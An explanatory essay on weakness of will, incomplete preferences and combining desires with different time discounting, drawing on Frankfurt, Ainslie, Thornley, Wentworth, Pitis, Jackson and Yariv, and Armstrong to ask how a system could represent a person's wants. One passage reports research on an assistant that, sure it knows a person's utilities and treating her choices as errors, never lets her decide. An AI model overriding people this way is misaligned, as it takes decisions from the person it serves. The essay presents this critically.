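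In reply, May and Holton (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, suggest that some students may have thought Joe had resolved to make the decision and then failed to make it. Their own experiments separated acting against one's judgement from breaking a resolution. In one story, Newman breaks his diet against both his judgement and his plan. In another, Christabel goes through with an affair she has planned, though she thinks it wrong and unwise. May and Holton conclude that neither acting against one's judgement nor breaking a resolution is enough by itself for people to call someone weak-willed, and that the morality of the action also matters. Holton thereby withdrew his claim about ordinary usage but kept the distinction between the two.

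The distinction matters because, if the smoker's present judgement and her old resolution disagree, a system that helps her avoid akrasia may have to help her break the resolution. Keeping a resolution is not always sensible, either. Holton gives the example of someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. Alison McIntyre argues that a person who gives up such a plan has failed at managing himself, but that sticking to it no matter what would be much worse. She also thinks it is usually better to break a resolution while admitting that one shouldn't than to invent an excuse.

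Holton argues that a resolution can withstand temptation because it includes a second intention not to let the temptation change the first. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, objects that temptation can undermine the second intention just as easily.

### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt saw the conflict as one among a person's desires. An addict may want both to take a drug and not to take it. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare describes his idea of a "second-order volition", a desire that a particular desire move her to act. The unwilling addict wants to be moved by her desire to abstain, while the "wanton" addict has the same two desires but doesn't care which one moves her.

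For Frankfurt, a person has free will when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. The unwilling addict lacks free will because she acts on a desire she would rather not act on. According to notes on Frankfurt from Pomona College, the wanton lacks it too, because she has no second-order volition for her actions to match.

When a person has two conflicting desires that are equally real, a system could follow the one the person wants to act on. It would help an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but doesn't want to act on the craving, to abstain. This approach wouldn't help with a wanton, who has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. A desire about a desire can also be misguided. Someone raised to be ashamed of being gay may want his attraction to men never to influence what he does, and it would be a mistake to treat that wish as authoritative merely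 because it is about his other desires.

### Bargaining with later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie starts from hyperbolic discounting. He argues that people resist imminent rewards by treating today's choice as a sign of what they will choose later. They set personal rules, such as "no cigarettes on weekdays", and count any breach as a lapse.

Suppose smoking on a given evening is worth 6 to someone at the time, abstaining is worth 10 to her the next day, and she discounts days as the hyperbolic agent at the gym discounts steps. If she considers only tonight, smoking is worth 6 and abstaining 5, so she smokes. Now suppose she believes that whatever she does tonight, she will do every night for a week. Smoking all week is worth 6 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/7), or about 15.6, and abstaining all week is worth 10 × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8), or about 17.2, so she abstains. Considering the whole week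 helps because tonight she already prefers to abstain on every later night. It wouldn't help an exponential discounter, whose preference between smoking and abstaining is the same for every night.

In effect, tonight's smoker is bargaining with the smokers of later evenings. She will give up her cigarette if that makes them likely enough to give up theirs. With these numbers, abstaining tonight is worth it only if it raises her chance of abstaining on each of the other six nights by at least about 38 percentage points. A lapse weakens her confidence that one good night will lead to others. If she comes to expect an increase smaller than that, she smokes again, which gives her even less reason to trust herself the next evening. She also has an incentive to find exceptions, since a cigarette at a wedding won't weaken her confidence if she can persuade herself that weddings don't count.

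Ainslie's model explains why a single cigarette can end months of abstinence, which is hard to explain if each choice is treated separately. It explains Sam's drinking less well, because a smoker whose bargain has collapsed prefers the cigarette when she lights it, whereas Sam still thinks it best to abstain. Perhaps his judgement is about his drinking in general and his desire is only about tonight's bottle, but then he hasn't clearly judged that tonight's drink is a mistake.

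### When the impulse is wiser

Acting against one's judgement is different from acting against one's interests. Davidson imagines being comfortably in bed after a hard day and remembering that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, one night will hardly matter, and getting up may spoil his sleep, so he judges it better to stay in bed. But the feeling that he ought to brush is too strong, and he gets up. This is akrasia, although he is neither indulging himself nor seriously harming his interests. Conversely, a smoker who believes that cigarettes are harmless damages her health while doing what she judges best.

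A person's judgement can also be morally worse than her impulse. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn comes to believe that he ought to hand over his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery, but rightly fails to do so. He bases his judgement mainly on the property rights of Jim's owner, Miss Watson, and leaves out his affection for Jim. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made the case famous, and McIntyre used it to question whether akrasia is always irrational.

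Nomy Arpaly's account of rationality helps to explain why. She argues that a person's best judgement is "just another belief", with no special authority over their other thoughts and feelings. Her example is Emily, who has always thought she should finish her doctorate in chemistry. Emily's talents don't suit the work, and she is very unlike the students who thrive on it. She grows sad and restless but discounts these feelings. One day she quits on impulse. Quitting conflicts with one of her beliefs but fits many more of her beliefs and desires, so Arpaly considers it rational, even though Emily can't see why.

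Defenders of the traditional view reply that anyone who ignores her own conclusion about what she has most reason to do has reasoned badly, even if things turn out well. Emily may have reasoned badly, but a system choosing on her behalf has to find the option that is best for her, and a flaw in how she decided to leave the laboratory is a poor reason to keep her there. A system that always sided with reflective judgement would make her stay, and would help Huck send Jim back to slavery.

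Always siding with impulse would be no better, since it would leave Sam with a hangover. Arpaly's argument seems to support choosing the option that fits most of what a person believes and cares about. That works for Emily but is less reliable for Huck. A boy with the same upbringing and less affection for Jim might have found that handing Jim over fitted his beliefs and desires very well. Handing Jim over is wrong because of what it would do to him, whatever Huck believes or wants.

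### Could a rational agent still represent such a person?

A consistent ranking needn't serve a person's own interests, as the example of the kidney donor showed. So the fact that people often act against their interests doesn't show that no rational agent could represent them. A more convincing argument starts from people who act against their own judgement, but it too depends on what a preference is.

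If preferences are judgements, behaviour is only imperfect evidence of them. An akratic smoker may always rank abstaining above smoking, in a way that satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and still sometimes fail to act on that ranking. A rational agent with her preferences would put the packet back at the kiosk, even on a day when she would buy it. Her purchase therefore doesn't show that she prefers smoking.

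If preferences are choices, as revealed preference theory holds, nobody can choose against their own preferences. An agent that represents a smoker trying to quit must then reproduce her lapses as well as her successes. If she takes a cigarette on one occasion and refuses it on another just like it, strictly preferring what she chooses each time, no single ranking fits both choices. A utility function therefore can't represent her choices, because they are inconsistent and not because they harm her. Someone who steadily smokes twenty cigarettes a day does himself far more damage, but a utility function can represent his choices.

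The judgement view suits a system that is meant to help, because if every choice reveals a preference, the system can never recognise a lapse. But the view makes claims about people's preferences harder to test. Someone could insist that a man who eats burgers every day prefers salad but is weak-willed, and what he eats could never by itself prove them wrong. To tell a lapse from a preference, an observer needs other evidence, such as what the man says, whether he regrets eating the burgers, and whether he would pay to keep them out of reach.

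## Whether desires that conflict now fit one utility function

A smoker who wants both a cigarette and healthy lungs may still satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, as long as she has a settled rate of exchange between the two. If an extra hour of life is worth three cigarettes to her, one utility function can include both, and she can rank every option even if she regrets what she gives up. Conflict is a problem for a single utility function only when a person has no such rate and so can't rank some pairs of options. Her preferences then violate the completeness axiom, and philosophers call those options incommensurable or incomparable for her.

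### A pay rise that settles nothing

Suppose a woman has two job offers, one as an accountant and one as a musician. She has thought hard about both and doesn't prefer either. If the two were exactly equal for her, any improvement to one, however slight, should make her prefer it. The accountancy firm then adds a dollar to the salary. She prefers this to the firm's first offer, but she still has no preference between accountancy and music. So the two original offers can't have been exactly equal for her. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

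In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, distinguishes two ways of having no preference between options, indifference and a preferential gap. If you are indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, adding one more bill to either pot makes you prefer it. If you have a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may well leave you still without a preference.

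A utility function cannot represent a gap of this kind. Call the accountancy job A, the same job with the extra dollar A+, and the music job B. The woman prefers neither A nor B to the other, so the function must give them the same number. The same is true of B and A+. But then A and A+ also have the same number, although she prefers A+.

A person who has to choose between a job in music and one in accountancy may toss a coin without being indifferent between them, though someone who identifies preferences with choices might say she is. Suppose she always takes an extra dollar when it is the only difference between two jobs, but picks music about half the time whether or not the accountancy firm adds a dollar. If she were indifferent, the added dollar would make her choose accountancy every time. Her choices fit better with her having no ranking of the two jobs than with her ranking them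 equally.

A more serious objection is that she may have a complete ranking and not know what it is. Someone who can't tell which of two distant towers is taller still can't tell after a builder adds one brick to the nearer one, yet the towers have definite heights. Similarly, the woman may not know how much she would enjoy a musician's life, and more information would then end her hesitation. Or she may be able to judge careers only to within a few dollars, and then the gaps in her ranking are tiny and make little difference to her.

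These explanations work well when the firm adds a dollar to its offer, but less well when it adds five thousand and she stays torn despite knowing both professions well. The small-improvement argument is more convincing when the person is better informed and when a larger improvement still leaves her undecided.

### Several utility functions instead of one

If one utility function can't represent a person's preferences, a set of them may. She then prefers one option to another only if all the functions agree. The economists Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004 that such a set exists for any agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, even if they aren't complete. The agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when the first has at least as much expected utility under every function in the set. If the preferences are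 also complete, a single function is enough.

To apply this to the two careers, we can score each job on love of the work and on pay. The woman is sure that each score should get between 40% and 60% of the weight, but she can't be more exact.

| | Love of the work | Pay | Total if love counts for 40% | Total if love counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accountancy | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| A+: accountancy with a rise | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
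| B: music | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

She prefers A+ to A because it beats A in both of the last two columns. Music loses to both accountancy jobs in the first of those columns and beats them both in the second, so she has no preference between music and either of them. The weights in between don't need checking, because an option that beats another at both extremes also beats it at every weight between them.

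Her gap also has definite limits. Accountancy wins under every weighting once its pay score rises above 15, and music wins under every weighting if that score falls below about 6.7. Between those points she has no preference. A system that represented her this way could confidently rule out a badly paid accountancy job and would still have nothing to say about the two offers in front of her. (Both desires here concern a single moment; desires that discount the future at different rates are harder to combine.)

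Requiring all the functions to agree leaves some options unranked, but it never produces a cycle, whereas following the majority can. Suppose she cares about pay, enjoyment and being near her family, and has three job offers. On pay the order is accountant, teacher, musician. On enjoyment it is musician, accountant, teacher, and on closeness to family it is teacher, musician, accountant. Accountant beats teacher on two of the three considerations, teacher beats musician on two, and musician beats accountant on two. If she followed the majority, her preferences would form a cycle and expose her to a money pump.

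### Trading down from a better job to a worse one

Incomplete preferences may be open to a money pump of their own. Thornley traces it to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who suggested it in 1997, and to Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose people can swap job offers, and the woman holds the accountancy offer with the rise.

1. Someone offers her the music job in exchange for A+. She doesn't prefer A+ to B, so she may accept.
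2. Someone then offers her accountancy without the rise in exchange for the music job. She doesn't prefer B to A, so she may accept this too.

She now has A, when she could have kept A+ by refusing both trades. She has lost a dollar and gained nothing in return, even if she knew from the start which trades she would be offered.

This money pump is weaker than the one for cyclic preferences. An agent with cyclic preferences prefers what it receives in every trade, so its preferences lead it to the loss. The woman's preferences only permit the loss, because she could refuse either trade without acting against any of them.

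Thornley therefore proposes a policy that agents with gaps never choose an option they rank below one they have already turned down. After giving up A+ for music, the woman may not swap music for A, because A is worse than A+. She keeps the music job, which she does not rank below A+. He argues that this policy protects her from every money pump against completeness.

The policy would be a poor defence if it sometimes made her choose an option she likes less. Thornley proves that it never does, assuming that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turns down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. She wouldn't have done so if both were worse than X, so at least one of them, say Y, is not. If Z is worse than X, the policy makes her take Y. She can't prefer Z to Y in this case. If she did, then since she prefers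 X to Z, she would by transitivity prefer X to Y, but Y is not worse than X.

According to Thornley, Gustafsson holds that rationality requires all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and gives money-pump arguments for each. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so they depend on his case for completeness. If an agent can rationally have incomplete preferences, those arguments don't apply to it.

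Thornley disputes a claim common among AI safety researchers, that "coherence theorems" show an agent must either maximise expected utility or be open to exploitation. He finds that none of the theorems they cite establishes this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, has nothing to do with exploitation. Money-pump arguments do concern it, but they rest on assumptions that an opponent can reject, such as that the agent won't adopt a policy like Thornley's.

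A defender of completeness can object that the policy gives weight to something that no longer matters. By the second trade, A+ is gone and the woman is choosing between music and ordinary accountancy. Someone who had held the music job all along could take either, so on this view she should be able to as well. Strotz made a similar complaint about resolute agents.

But Strotz's complaint has much less force here. A resolute agent may have to act against its current preference. For example, a person with cyclic preferences who tried to escape a money pump by sticking to a plan would at some point have to refuse an option she preferred. The woman who keeps the music job gives up nothing that she would rather have. Her earlier choice only settles a matter that her preferences leave open, so it is hard to see what requirement of reason she violates by following it.

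A second sequence is harder to handle. Suppose she starts with ordinary accountancy (A), and someone offers her music, which she could later swap for A+. If she declines, she ends up with A when she could have had A+. A policy about options she has already turned down can't prevent this, so she also needs to look ahead and avoid settling for A when she could later get something better. She can do this if she knows the offers in advance. If she doesn't, missing the rise seems more like failing to buy a winning lottery ticket than a flaw in her preferences. Still, people seldom know what offers are coming, so this protection is less complete in practice.

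### Does the policy fill in the gaps?

Critics of the policy suspect that it in effect gives the woman complete preferences. Once she has swapped A+ for music, she will refuse ordinary accountancy, exactly as someone who preferred music would. Each deadlock she breaks restricts her later choices, so her ranking seems to become more complete. An observer who watched one sequence of her choices could write down a utility function that would have produced them all. The critics add that if any of several complete rankings would suit her, she might as well pick one at the start.

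The critics are right about a single sequence, but preferences also concern what she would do on other occasions. If she faced the same offers again, she might keep A+ without any change in her preferences. Suppose she swaps accountancy for music, swaps back, and then refuses a music job that pays slightly more than the first. Thornley's policy allows this, whereas an agent that swapped freely because it ranked the two jobs equally would have taken the better-paid music job. One could still say that she liked accountancy best all along and only reached it indirectly, but that explanation would fail if she happily settled for music when starting again.

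The difference affects what a system acting on her behalf would spend. Someone who prefers music would give up something to secure it, while someone with a gap in her preferences might not pay even a dollar to switch from either job to the other. If the system treated the way she broke the deadlock as a preference, it would spend her money on making sure she got the music job, and she would have no reason to want that. Several complete rankings would fit her preferences, but that doesn't entitle the system to pick one for her. It would be choosing her career, and the gap doesn't show that she is willing to let someone else choose.

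### A committee in which everyone has a veto

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, recalls arguing four years earlier that any system with incomplete preferences behaves like a committee of utility maximisers if nobody can exploit it. Each member, or "subagent", has its own utility function and a veto, so the committee accepts a trade only if no member objects.

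The set of functions in the table already has this structure, with one subagent for each extreme weighting. Wentworth's picture adds the rule that the person keeps what she has when the subagents disagree. One subagent vetoes a move to music if she is an accountant, and the other vetoes a move to accountancy if she is a musician. Two people with identical preferences could therefore spend their lives in different careers because of where they started. Wentworth's main example was a financial market, whose traders each refuse a deal that leaves them worse off.

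Many people will recognise themselves in this picture, especially those who have stayed for years in a job they doubted. But the committee represents a pattern of choice, and such a pattern doesn't show that a mind contains separate parts that bargain. The veto rule also gives no guidance to a school-leaver with neither career, since she has no current job to keep. And it fits the akratic smoker poorly, because she would never start smoking if a subagent with a veto objected.

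### Why the committee might merge

Wentworth later changed his mind. A colleague persuaded him that a committee of this kind misses gains that all its members want, and that it could obtain them by agreeing on a single ranking. His example is two people, John and David, who share a pizza and have these utilities:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
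| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy follow the same pattern as A, A+ and B. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the trade. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. So they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

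Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which John agrees not to veto trading mushroom for anchovy and David agrees not to veto trading anchovy for pepperoni. Suppose that half the time they will hold mushroom and be offered anchovy, and half the time they will hold anchovy and be offered pepperoni. With the vetoes, they keep the pizza they hold, and David's average utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. With the contract, they accept both trades, and David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to 2.

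The simple contract fails if the second kind of offer is much more common. If they hold mushroom a quarter of the time and anchovy three quarters of the time, David would lose his anchovy so often that his average would fall from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth's solution is to randomise when they sign, so that David gives up his veto with a probability of only one third. Anchovy then turns up as often as before, every mushroom pizza in effect becomes pepperoni, and both gain 0.25.

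Wentworth argues that a similar contract is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. An agent that keeps accepting such contracts will end up with preferences that a utility function can represent. If he is right, the gaps in the woman's ranking are unstable, because by her own standards she would gain from closing them.

He calls the argument a sketch and points out several weaknesses. The committee members ignore the future when they trade but think ahead when they sign the contract. That makes sense if a far-sighted designer, or evolution, sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. It is odder in one person, because someone who can think ahead when she signs can also do so when she trades. If John and David knew that pepperoni would follow anchovy, they could accept both trades as a package without changing their preferences.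 The members must also agree about which offers are likely, or there may be no odds that suit them both.

The contract also makes it hard for a system to find out what someone wants. David keeps his veto two thirds of the time because of how often the offers come, and the same tastes would produce a different ranking if the offers were different. The resulting utility function would describe a settlement between two desires in a particular market, and nobody could work out the desires from it. Such a settlement helps most when someone faces many small trades. A woman who chooses a career once or twice in her life has few chances to gain from it, and she may not want to commit in advance to choosing by lottery.

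### Forced choices that look like mistakes

People choose between options they can't rank, and an observer may misread those choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an assistant that learns what a person wants from her choices between pairs of options. The person is fully rational but has two utility functions, and she must choose every time. She does so by weighing the two functions against each other. Because she has no fixed way to trade one off against the other, the weight she uses varies a little from one choice to the next, so she sometimes picks one option and sometimes the other.

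Benavoli and colleagues prove that, if the weight varies only slightly, her answers look like those of someone with a single utility function who makes random errors. Suppose that, in the careers example, love of the work has an average weight of 52%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. She picks music over accountancy whenever that weight is above 50%, which is about 66% of the time. After the rise, she picks music about 47% of the time. An observer who assumed she had a single ranking would conclude that she often gets her own preferences wrong.

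Her apparent errors are not spread evenly, though. Between A and A+ she always takes the rise, since no weighting favours less money. On the average weighting, A+ beats A by 0.48 and music beats A by 0.4. If she had one utility function and made errors of a constant size, these similar margins would make her about as unreliable in the first comparison as in the second, and she would turn down the extra money about a third of the time. In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, the noise grows with the conflict between the two utilities. An observer who looked only at how often she reversed herself would miss this pattern.

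This mistake can lead an assistant to override the person. Benavoli and colleagues study an assistant that can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person stop it. If it is certain that it knows her utilities and believes that her answers contain errors, it never lets her decide, because by its calculation her decision can only make things worse. Yet she may have made no errors. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people answer that two options are incomparable, and learning several utility functions instead of one. If a rational person can answer in that way, leaving the decision to her is never worse than the alternatives under every one of her utilities. They point out that people who rate language models' answers usually have to pick a winner, so the same problem may affect the data that developers use to train those models.

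In a simulation, they also recovered two hidden utility functions from 100 choices in which the simulated chooser could accept more than one option. They recovered how each function ranked the options, but not its numerical values. This shows that the method can work when the chooser behaves as the model assumes, but the simulation did not test it on real people.

Real inconsistency has other sources, and even the uneven pattern of errors doesn't prove that someone has two utilities. A woman with one complete ranking who was unsure how much she would enjoy music might also waver between the careers and never waver about the dollar. The two cases call for different help, since a month with an orchestra might settle her mind but leave a woman with two utilities as torn as before. Neither woman is being careless, and an assistant would be wrong to overrule either of them as unreliable.

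## Combining desires with different time horizons

The woman torn between accountancy and music couldn't say exactly how much weight to give each desire. Someone who knows the weights exactly can still have time-inconsistent preferences if she discounts one desire faster than the other. Discounting a single desire exponentially never makes anyone abandon a plan, but when she adds together two desires discounted exponentially at different rates, she may change her mind every day.

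### The Procrastinator's Peril

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example called the Procrastinator's Peril. Each day an agent either works or plays. It values a day of play at 0.5 and a day of work at 0.3. For each day of delay, it multiplies the value of play by 0.5, because it cares mostly about today's fun, and the value of work by 0.9, because the benefits of work come later in any case. The agent values a plan by adding up the discounted values of all its days of play and work.

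| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once, today, and work every day after that. Today, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Viewed from today, play tomorrow is worth 0.25 and work 0.27, and work is also worth more than play on every later day. But when tomorrow comes, the agent recalculates and play is again worth 0.5 against 0.3, so it plays and plans to start work the day after. An agent that recalculates every morning therefore plays every day and scores 1, the lowest value in the table.

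If the agent cared only about play, it would play every day and never regret it, and if it cared only about work, it would work every day. Adding the two desires causes the trouble, but only for some pairs of values. If a day of work were worth 0.6, the agent would choose work every morning and never be tempted.

### Why fixed weights fail

Pitis proves that the trouble is general. He asks for a way of combining desires that meets these conditions:

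- Each desire taken alone, and the combined preference, satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- Each desire, and the combined preference, is time-consistent, or in Pitis's term *dynamically consistent*.
- If two options are equally good by every desire, they are equally good overall. Pitis calls this *Pareto indifference*.
- The method works for any set of desires, and every desire can make a difference to the result.

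His theorem is that no combined preference can meet all of these conditions when the discount factors may differ. No reward function that looks only at the agent's present situation and action, and ignores its history, can combine such desires. (Computer scientists call a reward of this kind Markovian.)

The proof relies on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The axioms and Pareto indifference together imply that the combined value is a weighted sum, with the same weights in every situation. Suppose those weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the agent is comparing two plans that begin tomorrow. If it discounts each desire's value by that desire's own factor and then adds the results, tomorrow's values get the weights *w*₁γ₁ and *w*₂γ₂. If it adds the values first and then applies a single discount factor γ, as dynamic consistency requires, they get the weights *w*₁γ and *w*₂γ. The two calculations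 agree only if γ₁ and γ₂ both equal γ. For the procrastinator, the first calculation gives tomorrow's play and work the weights 0.5 and 0.9, and the second gives them equal weights.

Desires with the same discount factor can be combined without difficulty. Pitis wonders whether a system could apply one objectively correct discount factor to every desire. That would remove the problem, but the system would then not be following the person's own time preferences.

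### Keeping count of the days

Pitis's remedy is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each desire's weight by its own discount factor. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. A second day of play now counts for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a day of work for 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, the same values as when the agent looked ahead from the first day. The agent goes to work and keeps working. It needs to store only one extra number for each desire, rather than its whole history.

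This turns the procrastinator into a resolute agent bound by its first-day preferences, which Pitis calls a first-period dictatorship. Each day, the weight of play relative to work falls to five ninths of its previous value. By the eleventh day, the agent would turn down a day of play worth 100, although it was at first willing to skip work for one worth 0.5. The remedy also does not determine the overall discount factor. Pitis regards choosing that factor as a question about values, and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

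He doesn't think anyone should follow first-day preferences forever. As a compromise, he proposes "historical discounting". Each day the agent mixes the weights it inherited with the weights the person would choose afresh, giving the inherited ones a share η. He tries this on a procrastinator whose tastes shift over the first ten days, from wanting to play every day to wanting to play about one day in ten.

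| η | Best plan | Value by first-day preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 days, then one day in ten | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 days, then one day in ten | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play one day in ten | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 days, then play one day in ten | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

Setting η to 0.98 instead of 1 lowers the value by first-day preferences by only 0.002, and it frees the person from working without a break for life. The loss is small because someone who discounts the future exponentially barely cares what happens after fifty days. However, the compromise gives up strict consistency, and somebody still has to choose η.

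### Groups whose members differ in patience

Economists had found the same problem in groups. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) imagine a couple, Constantine and Patience, who share all their consumption and enjoy it equally. Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and Patience one of 0.8, and they choose the option with the larger combined discounted utility. Offered 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow, they compare 10 + 10 = 20 with 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 and take the 10. If both options are delayed by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15. This reversal shows that the couple is present-biased, even though neither partner is individually.

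This happens because the weight Constantine gives to later days soon shrinks to almost nothing, so choices about the distant future depend mostly on Patience. Jackson and Yariv show that any weighted sum of exponential discounters with different discount factors is present-biased. If a large group's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a benefit *t* steps away is exactly 1/(1 + *t*), the hyperbolic function from the gym example. A group whose members are all time-consistent could therefore decide to buy a gym membership and later decide not to use it. The result also makes present bias harder to measure, because a researcher who averages over people with different discount factors may find a bias that none of them has.

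Jackson and Yariv then look beyond adding up utilities and consider every smooth way of giving a group a single utility function. They impose two conditions. *Unanimity* means that if every member prefers one stream of consumption to another, so does the group. *Time consistency*, as they define it, means that delaying two streams equally doesn't change how the group ranks them, and that the ranking doesn't depend on periods in which the streams are identical. They prove that if the members' discount factors differ, a group can meet both conditions only by following a dictator, a single member whose preferences settle every choice.

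Using a compromise discount factor violates unanimity, because it can reject an option that every member prefers. Suppose one member cares only about today and another cares equally about all days. The group must choose between two streams of units over three days, either 10, 10 and 10 or 11, 4 and 16. The first member prefers the second stream because it provides 11 units today instead of 10. The other member also prefers it because its total is 31 instead of 30. But a planner who uses the average discount factor of 0.5 values the streams at 17.5 and 17, and so chooses the first. Majority voting doesn't solve the problem either, since it produces cycles unless a majority shares a discount factor.

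In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, Millner and Heal (2016) object that this definition of time consistency is too strong because it combines the properties that Halevy separated. On this reading, Jackson and Yariv have shown that the group's preferences can't be stationary. They become inconsistent only if the group must also judge future streams in the same way at every date. If the group drops that requirement and multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor as time passes, it can be consistent without a dictator. Pitis applies this weighting rule to desires.

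The objection also applies to an experiment by Jackson and Yariv, in which people chose payments for a group whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. But the planners made each choice once and could not revise it later, so Millner and Heal take the results as evidence only against stationarity.

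Millner and Heal illustrate the case for letting the weights shrink with twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at sixty. Ada is impatient and spends most of hers in ten years, while Bertha saves. A planner who gave the twins the same weights at every date would then give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would find that unfair. Shrinking weights prevent it because they amount to judging each twin's life by everything she has enjoyed since the inheritance. When successive generations decide how fast to extract a country's oil, Millner and Heal think it more realistic to assume that each generation will start afresh, though they don't claim that it should.

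Even when everyone's weight shrinks over time, the plan eventually favours the more patient people. In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that runs a hotel for two owners. The hotel now earns each owner $3 million a year. If they expand it, each loses $1 million that year and earns $6 million in every later year. Alice, with a discount factor of 2/3, wants to expand at once, and Bob, with a factor of 1/3, never wants to. The sum of their discounted earnings is highest, at about $14.1 million, if they wait exactly two years. It is $13.5 million if they never expand and $13 million if they expand at once. An agent that recalculated each year with equal weights would always want to wait two more years, so the hotel would never expand.

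Bahmani and colleagues prove that the agent can avoid this by counting the steps since it began. They also prove that after a finite number of steps, the agent follows the most patient owner's preferences and uses the other owners' preferences only to break ties.

### Is one person like a group?

Jackson and Yariv conclude in *Collective Time Preferences* that a decision maker who embodies several "personalities" must be time-inconsistent. The mathematics does apply to individuals, since the calculations are the same whether the discount factors belong to two people or to one person's desires for play and work. The assumption that all parties share the same outcomes even fits an individual better than a household, whose members may eat different dinners, because all of a person's desires have to share one life.

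The case for the theorem's conditions is weaker for one person's desires than for a group. A group shouldn't have a dictator, because ignoring the other members wrongs them, but a person can ignore a craving without wronging it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would be glad if her desire to abstain always prevailed, and a system that gave weight to her craving for the sake of fairness would not help her. For someone like her, the theorem's one consistent option, letting a single desire always decide, may be the right one. It is much less attractive for someone who values both her work and her evenings with friends.

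The story of the twins is also hard to apply to one person's desires. The date of the inheritance is a natural starting point for the twins, but a person seldom has a day on which all her desires had their proper weights. If she starts counting on a Monday, she plays that day and works from Tuesday, but if she starts on a Friday, she will have played all week by then.

It is also unproven that people have separate desires with different discount factors. Such desires would produce present bias, but so would a single hyperbolic discount function, and it may not be possible to tell the two apart from people's choices between rewards at different dates.

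### Armstrong's three repairs

Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, asks what to do with a person who does have two such desires. At each turn *t*, the person values the future at

R*ₜ* = Σ (γ*ₗ*^τ × long-term reward at *t* + τ) + Σ (γ*ₛ*^τ × short-term reward at *t* + τ),

where each sum runs over τ = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and γ*ₛ* is smaller than γ*ₗ*. The short-term reward might come from food, sex or drugs. The person makes long-term plans, gives in when a pleasure comes within reach, and starts the calculation again at the next turn with both weights back at full strength. Armstrong considers three repairs and finds none of them ideal.

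**Freezing the reward** means that the person keeps today's valuation permanently, as in Pitis's remedy. After τ turns, the short-term reward has (γₛ/γₗ)^τ of its original weight relative to the long-term one. (Armstrong's post prints this fraction upside down.) With a short-term discount factor of 0.5 and a long-term one of 0.99, about a thousandth of that weight is left after ten turns. The person becomes consistent but loses almost all concern for the short-term reward they used to enjoy.

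One way to remove the inconsistency is to make the two discount factors equal. If both become 0.99, a pleasure available every day counts for 100 times its daily value in the person's plans, up from 2 times, so the person makes long-term plans around indulgences that used to matter only when they were close. If both become 0.5, the long-term reward shrinks by the same proportion. The effect on Pitis's procrastinator is worse. With equal factors, play at 0.5 beats work at 0.3 on every day of every plan, so the procrastinator plays forever and never intends to work.

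**Reproducing the person's usual mix.** Armstrong suggests designing a new reward that leads to about the same balance of indulgence and restraint as the person's typical life, but more efficiently. For example, someone who drinks one evening a week, often before an early start, might keep the evening but move it to Friday. How much indulgence to keep depends on how the person sees it. They may want to be rid of it if they see it as a sin, which amounts to freezing. They may want to keep all of it if they see it as a quirk, or slightly less than they have now if they see it as an indulgence.

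This repair seems the most humane of the three, but the new reward no longer follows from the original desires alone. How often people give in also depends on their surroundings, so a person who walks past a doughnut shop every day would get a higher reward for doughnuts than someone with the same desires who lives across town. The repair also treats a person's habits as a guide to the life they want. The naive procrastinator plays every day while always planning to work, so copying their usual behavior would make the failure permanent. To avoid this, a system would have to know which habits the person endorses, and the two reward functions don't contain that information.

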